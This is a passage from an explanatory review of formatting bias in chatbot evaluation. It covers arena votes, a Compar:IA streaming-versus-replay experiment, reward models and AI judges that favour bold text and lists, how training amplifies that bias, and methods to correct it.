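RSI Arena offers some evidence on whether careless voting explains the preference. Huang and colleagues counted only votes from people who had enough time to read both answers, and lists still had a clear positive weight in both rounds. People who clicked almost immediately therefore can't have produced the result, though those who had time to read the answers may not have read them.

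### The same words, delivered differently

None of these arenas deliberately varied how an answer was presented while keeping its words the same. A cost-saving measure on Compar:IA did so by accident, though it changed how answers appeared on the screen, not their formatting. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analyses what happened.

Chatbots normally *stream* their answers, meaning the text appears gradually as the model writes it. From March 2026, Compar:IA stored recent answers. When someone typed a question that a model had already answered, the platform randomly either streamed a new answer from the model or replayed a stored one. The developers meant replays to look like streaming, but a fault shortened the pauses. Half the replays were complete within 0.3 seconds, compared with 4.3 seconds for new answers.

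Replayed answers won 22 per cent of the 474 votes in which they faced a new answer and the voter picked a winner. By comparing answers to the same question, Chen and colleagues estimate that replaying an answer lowered its chance of winning by 25.8 percentage points, plus or minus about nine.

The data also included 265 stored texts that had received votes both when streamed and when replayed. These texts won 57 per cent of their votes when streamed and 29 per cent when replayed. Voters could attach labels to explain their choice, and they were 23 percentage points less likely to call a text "complete" when it was replayed, 12 points more likely to call it "superficial" and 7 points more likely to call it "incorrect". Not all of these texts had been part of the random draw, but the result agrees closely with the randomised comparison.

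Delivery alone can therefore change votes a great deal. Instant answers lost here, although Compar:IA's designers had suggested that people might see faster answers as more fluent or reliable. Streamed answers that took longer than usual had no detectable advantage, so voters weren't simply rewarding the wait. Chen and colleagues suggest that people give credit for work they can see, or that text is easier to follow when it appears gradually, but their data can't separate these explanations. Some arenas already adjust for delivery. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* lists loading time among its style controls, along with length and Markdown.

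The experiment shows that people can attribute to an answer's content a difference that came from its presentation. So when voters call a formatted answer "more complete", that is weak evidence that it contains more. Voters in this experiment also gave "clear formatting" as a reason nearly as often as "complete" (16 and 20 per cent), so some evidently consider layout part of a good answer. The experiment doesn't show that bold or bullets change votes, and it covered only questions that people had asked before, many of them short, such as what the capital of France is.

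### Swayed by looks, or choosing better answers?

The French results could mean that formatting sways voters regardless of content. The delivery experiment makes this more plausible, and so does the finding that bold text is less strongly associated with votes in longer conversations.

The other reading is that better answers tend to be better organised. Models that use more formatting have higher ratings on Compar:IA (a correlation of 0.60), but the ratings come from the same votes, so the correlation fits either reading. Controlling for each model's strength doesn't distinguish them, because a model's answers vary in quality. The same model might put five phrases in bold when it has five good points and none when it refuses to answer. Bold text would then be correlated with winning even if no voter noticed it.

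Both readings could be partly true, and bold text could also win votes by helping people find what they asked for. The votes can't be used to separate that effect from surface appeal, because none of these arenas tested whether voters had understood the answers. Research on software and websites has found that preference only roughly predicts performance, so the votes are a poor substitute for such a test.

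This is why Zilinskas and colleagues call for an experiment that varies an answer's presentation but not its content. LMSYS had announced plans in 2024 for randomised trials of length and Markdown. An arena could collect two models' answers as usual, then randomly choose whether to show each answer's bold phrases in bold or plain type. The words would stay the same, and the better answer would be no more likely to keep its bold. Lists would be harder to test, because removing the bullets from a series of short points doesn't leave a readable paragraph.

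In about half the contests, only one of the two answers would keep its bold. If the answer with bold won 52.6 per cent of those contests, the arena would need about 2,900 votes on them for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect, or about 5,800 votes in all. Compar:IA has been collecting around 6,500 decisive French votes a month, so the experiment would take less than a month.

Asking voters a few questions about the answers after they vote would show whether the bold helped them understand. If bold won votes without improving scores on these questions, its advantage would be surface appeal, but if it also improved scores, voters would have had a good reason to prefer it. This part of the experiment would probably take longer, because differences in comprehension may be small and many people would skip the questions.

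## What reward models and AI judges reward

Many reward models favour answers with bold text and lists, even over unformatted answers with the same words. So do many AI judges, which are general chatbots that a developer asks to compare two answers. Training a chatbot on such scores can make it use this formatting heavily, even if the scores favour it only moderately.

### How a preference becomes a habit

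Suppose a developer collects 100 pairs of answers to household questions, each with one bulleted answer and one paragraph. People choose the bulleted answer in 60 of the pairs. They may like bullets, or the model that gives better advice may also happen to use them, and the labels don't record the reason.

Developers usually train a reward model with the same Bradley–Terry formula that arenas use for their rankings. The model learns to score answers so that the difference between two scores predicts which answer people chose. If bulleted answers won 60% of comparisons and bullets were the only thing the model could detect, it would learn to give them a bonus of about 0.41, because σ(0.41) = 0.6. A real reward model also processes the words, and if it could detect good advice perfectly, its scores could depend on the advice alone. But bullets are much easier to detect than sound advice about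 boilers, so they will probably raise the score too.

The developer then uses the scores to choose the chatbot's answers or to train it. The simplest method is *best-of-n* selection, in which the chatbot writes several answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Suppose the chatbot uses bullets in 30 per cent of its answers, and its answers are otherwise equally good. If it writes four answers, at least one will have bullets 76 per cent of the time (1 − 0.7⁴), and even a tiny bonus for bullets is enough for a bulleted answer to win.

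Reinforcement learning changes the chatbot itself. It raises the chatbot's average score, minus a penalty for drifting away from how it originally wrote. If training fully succeeds and the answers differ only in their bullets, then

new odds of bullets = old odds × e^(b/η)

where b is the bonus and η is the strength of the penalty. With a penalty of 1, a bonus of 0.41 raises the share of answers with bullets from 30 to 39 per cent. With a penalty of 0.1, it raises the share to 96 per cent, although 40 per cent of the original choices went against bullets.

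### The same answer with and without bold

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration of each step in *From Lists to Emojis*. They began with four large collections of labelled pairs, including about 50,000 votes by visitors to Chatbot Arena and about 170,000 choices GPT-4 had made for AlpacaEval, a benchmark that uses it as a judge. People and GPT-4 both tended to choose answers with bold, lists and exclamation marks, but GPT-4's preferences were usually stronger. GPT-4 also favoured emoji and links, which people did not.

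The same was true of length. The answers people chose were on average 20 per cent longer than the ones they rejected, while the answers GPT-4 chose were 36 per cent longer. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because people and GPT-4 judged different answers to different questions. As with the arena votes, the formatted answers may also have been better.

The second experiment avoided that problem. Zhang and colleagues took answers that had a particular feature, such as bold text, and removed only that feature, making 200 pairs for each feature. The table shows how often several judges and reward models chose the version with the feature, counting a tie as half a win. A judge with no preference would score about 50 per cent.

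| | Bold | Lists | Emoji | Links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% | 87.3% |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.3% | 88.8% | 97.3% | 75.0% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% | 64.5% |
| OffsetBias | 77.5% | 84.0% | 28.0% | 62.0% |
| ArmoRM | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% | 27.0% |

All five favoured bold, but their preferences differed on everything else. GPT-4's figure for lists may be slightly too high. The detailed results show that it chose the list in 44.5 per cent of pairs and rated 53 per cent as ties, which gives 71 per cent if each tie counts as half a win.

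OffsetBias is a version of FsfairX that other researchers retrained to remove several biases, but not formatting bias. It favoured bold text less than FsfairX did but favoured lists more, so reducing some biases doesn't necessarily reduce others.

Bold could also reverse GPT-4's choice between two different answers. In one example, two answers correctly calculated the length of a building's shadow, and GPT-4 preferred the one with more formal mathematics. When Zhang and colleagues bolded the key terms in the other answer, GPT-4 preferred that one instead. They regard the switch as a mistake, but no people judged these pairs, and since both answers were correct, someone who just wanted to follow the steps might also have preferred the bolded one.

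### A few biased examples

Zhang and colleagues tested how little biased data it takes to create a preference for formatting. They removed all the answers with bold or lists from a set of training pairs, then added a small number of pairs in which the formatted version always won.

A reward model trained without added biased pairs chose bold text 57.5 per cent of the time. When pairs favouring bold made up 0.7 per cent of the data, that rose to 88 per cent. An even smaller share, about one biased pair in 700, raised the preference for lists from 51 to 71.5 per cent. Adding ten times as many raised it only to 79.5 per cent.

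These figures probably exaggerate how easily a few labels could bias an ordinary reward model. Ordinary training data includes some pairs in which the formatted answer loses, which would counteract the biased pairs. Here, the rest of the training data contained no bold or lists, so it had no such pairs.

Zhang and colleagues then compared three methods of training a chatbot with a reward model that favoured both bold text and lists. In offline DPO, the chatbot learned once from its own best and worst answers, as scored by the reward model. In iterative DPO, it did this for three rounds, writing new answers for each. In PPO, a form of reinforcement learning, the reward model scored new answers throughout training.

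| | Answers with bold | Answers with lists |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.4% | 27.0% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% |

The methods that kept scoring new answers increased bold much more. As a chatbot uses more bold in its answers, the reward model has more opportunities to reward it.

After iterative DPO, the chatbot's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 10.2 to 33.1 per cent. Its score on a test of school mathematics rose only from 76.9 to 80.5, and its score on a programming test fell slightly. The training wasn't mainly meant to improve those skills, and the chatbot's answers may have improved in other ways. But AlpacaEval's judge is GPT-4, so some of the wins may be due to the extra formatting.

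We can't tell from the table how much of the increase came from the biased pairs, because it has no row for a reward model trained without them. Ordinary preference data may be enough to cause such an increase. Another group had trained a chatbot from the same starting point, using a reward model that Zhang and colleagues had not tampered with, and 41.5 per cent of the chatbot's answers contained bold text.

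Best-of-n selection had a smaller effect. As the number of candidate answers grew, the share of selected answers with bold text rose from 42.8 to 51.9 per cent, and the share with lists rose from 57.1 to 64.4 per cent. These increases are smaller than in the household example, which assumes that the answers are otherwise equal. In practice, the reward model also responds to differences in content.

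### Habits and instructions

Chatbots learn to format from more than reward models. *The Last Fingerprint* (Freeburg, 2026) compared ten essays from each of two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The version that had only learned to predict text used 28 headings, bullets and other Markdown features, while the version tuned for conversation used five. Freeburg attributes the formatting habit to the large amount of Markdown in web text. The comparison is rough because it used only ten essays per version, but it suggests that tuning can reduce formatting as well as increase it.

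Developers can also tell a chatbot how to format its answers. When Freeburg asked 12 models to write in flowing prose without Markdown, 11 used no Markdown and the other used very little. Anthropic's instructions to Claude about lists work this way, without changing what Claude learned from a reward model. Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly cited ease of reading as the reason for their formatting choices.

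### Newer judges

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five AI judges on answers written in both Markdown and plain prose. Each judge's score is the share of pairs in which it chose Markdown minus the share in which it chose prose, averaged over both orders of presentation. A score of 0 means no preference, and 1 means the judge always chose Markdown.

| Judge | Preference for Markdown | Preference for longer answers |
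|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o | 0.10 | −0.04 |

GPT-4 was therefore not the only model with a strong preference for formatting, though GPT-4o barely had one. Soumik writes that every model preferred Markdown much more strongly than length, but Llama's figures don't match this. Newer models may judge differently.

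Two people also judged 30 of the pairs and chose Markdown 57 per cent of the time on average. Four of the AI judges chose it between 73 and 97 per cent of the time on the same pairs, which suggests that they liked Markdown more than these two people did. Soumik takes the gap as confirmation that the judges were biased and that Markdown had no real advantage in readability. But 60 human choices have a margin of error of at least 12 percentage points, so people in general may have a clear preference for Markdown or none. Their preferences also don't show whether Markdown was easier to read.

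A single bullet can affect an AI judge's assessment of an answer. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) describes a test in which three judges compared the same factual answer with and without a bullet in front of it and chose the version more faithful to the facts. The size of the preference depended on the answer's length, so a single score may not describe how a judge responds to formatting in general.

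### Correcting the scores

Zhang and colleagues tried two ways of removing the preference from a reward model. Deleting every training pair with bold or lists brought the preferences down to about 50 per cent. But it also removed 57 per cent of the data and made the reward model worse at recognising good answers. Its accuracy on the hardest set of chat questions in a standard test fell from 71.4 to 64.4 per cent.

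The other method kept the data and trained the reward model to give two scores, one for quality and one for formatting. Training penalised correlation between the quality score and the amount of bold or the number of list items. This reduced the preference for bold from 89 to 50.5 per cent and for lists from 92.5 to 53 per cent, while accuracy on the hard chat questions rose slightly to 72.8 per cent. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) also reports a method that brings both preferences close to 50 per cent. Its figures for the uncorrected reward model are identical to Zhang and colleagues', so the two papers may not provide independent evidence of the original bias.

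Newer corrections often use a benchmark called RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model prefers a correct answer to a wrong one. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) explains that each answer comes in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown. In the "Hard" comparisons, the wrong answer always has the more elaborate style:

- a short correct answer against a detailed wrong one in plain text
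- a short correct answer against a detailed wrong one with Markdown
- a detailed correct answer in plain text against a detailed wrong one with Markdown

Only the last comparison separates the effect of Markdown from that of length and detail, so a low overall score on the Hard comparisons could come mostly from a preference for longer answers.

In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) changed reward models without retraining them. They had a language model write 500 answers in Markdown and then remove only the symbols. They used a tool that splits a model's internal activity into separate features to find the ten that responded most strongly and consistently to the symbols, then switched those ten off. Accuracy on the Hard comparisons rose by an average of 7.3 percentage points across six reward models.

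A reward model could get a perfect score on the Hard comparisons by always choosing the plainer answer, but it would then fail the "Easy" ones, in which the correct answer has the more elaborate style. The improvement is therefore convincing only if accuracy does not drop elsewhere, and Sun and colleagues report that overall performance did not drop.

*BiasReducer* (2026) introduces a test made up of arena votes in which people rejected an answer that was at least 30 per cent longer than the other and had at least as much Markdown. This test has a similar weakness, because a reward model that always chose the shorter answer would get every pair right. It also needs a matching set in which people chose the longer answer.

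Soumik tried to improve AI judges by changing their instructions. In the most successful method, the judge scored the answers on several criteria and explained its reasoning, then repeated the comparison with the answers in the opposite order. Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with human choices rose by 11.5 percentage points, but this doesn't show that Markdown influenced its verdicts less.

A preference of 50 per cent is the right target only if formatting has no value to the reader. If a heading helps people find a fact, a good reward model should give it some credit. To decide how much, a developer would need to know how well people used each version, which preference labels don't record.

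### Pages that a search agent reads

Formatting may also affect which sources a chatbot cites. In *CITECHOICE*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) had GPT-5.4 search the web to answer 130 everyday questions. From the results, they selected 113 pairs of pages, with both pages in each pair supporting the same fact. Another model then made two versions of one page from each pair, one in continuous prose and one with headings and lists or a table. GPT-5.4 wrote its final answer again with each version. The researchers separately varied the order of the two pages but kept the rest of the search record the same.

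The main test was whether GPT-5.4 cited the page at all. The share of answers citing the structured version was 4.5 percentage points higher, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from −1.4 to 10.4, so the result is inconclusive. GPT-5.4 did cite the structured version about 0.50 more times per answer (0.20 to 0.84). It did so without citing more sources overall or giving less credit to the other page in the pair.

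The two versions differed in wording as well as layout. Only 36 per cent of the sentences in the structured version appeared word for word in the prose. To isolate the effect of layout, Selvam and Ghosh added a test in which a program put each sentence of the prose version, unchanged, on its own line as a list item. Any difference in citations would then have to come from the list format or from chance.

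Across all 113 pairs, GPT-5.4 cited the list version more often, by 6.7 percentage points (1.1 to 12.4). To check repeatability, Selvam and Ghosh had already chosen 30 groups of questions for GPT-5.4 to answer a second time. In those groups, it cited the list version less often, by 1.7 points in the original answers and 8.3 points in the new ones. The average of the two could easily be due to chance. GPT-5.4's decision about whether to cite a page also changed in 15 per cent of cases with identical input. The mechanical test therefore gives no firm evidence that lists increase citations.

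Even a clear result would have applied only to machine readers. The experiment counted citations and involved no people. GPT-5.4 received the list markers as characters in a stream of text, so the experiment couldn't test how white space, eye movements or forgetting earlier items affect human readers. The mechanical version resembles Campbell's "blanket" bullets, which didn't help human readers find answers faster.

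### Scoring Markdown as readability

Some researchers treat more Markdown as an improvement in itself. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *MDEval*, created a benchmark of 20,000 questions to measure how well chatbots use Markdown without being asked. After a chatbot answers, GPT-4o rewrites the answer in Markdown "to make the output more structured, and increase the readability". The benchmark then compares the layout of the two versions:

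score = 1 − (edits needed to turn one layout into the other) / (length of the longer layout)

The score measures how closely a chatbot's formatting matches GPT-4o's preferences. An answer scores 1 if GPT-4o would change nothing. If a chatbot gave the radiator advice as a single paragraph and GPT-4o turned it into a heading and five bullets, the paragraph would score close to zero, however clear it was. DeepSeek-V2 scored 0.946, GPT-4o itself 0.865, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.569.

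Chen and colleagues checked the scores against the votes of people who chose which of two answers they preferred, apparently with the quality of the Markdown in mind. Leaving out ties, the scores matched the votes 84.1 per cent of the time. With ties included, agreement fell to 63.4 per cent, slightly below the 65.4 per cent that the researchers got by asking GPT-4o to rate the answers. The researchers had also filtered out questions that seemed not to need a structured answer, so the remaining questions favoured Markdown.

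Training on the benchmark's questions can also give other models the preference. Chen and colleagues trained a weak model, Baichuan2, on answers by the model that had done best in the human votes. After 1,600 examples, Baichuan2's score had risen from 0.171 to 0.73, and it had learned to format its answers more like GPT-4o.

No one in the study answered questions about what they had read. Chen and colleagues nevertheless claim that good Markdown reduces mental effort and makes material easier to understand. They cite a book on instructional text and Morkes and Nielsen's 1997 research on web writing, whose usability scores did not measure comprehension.
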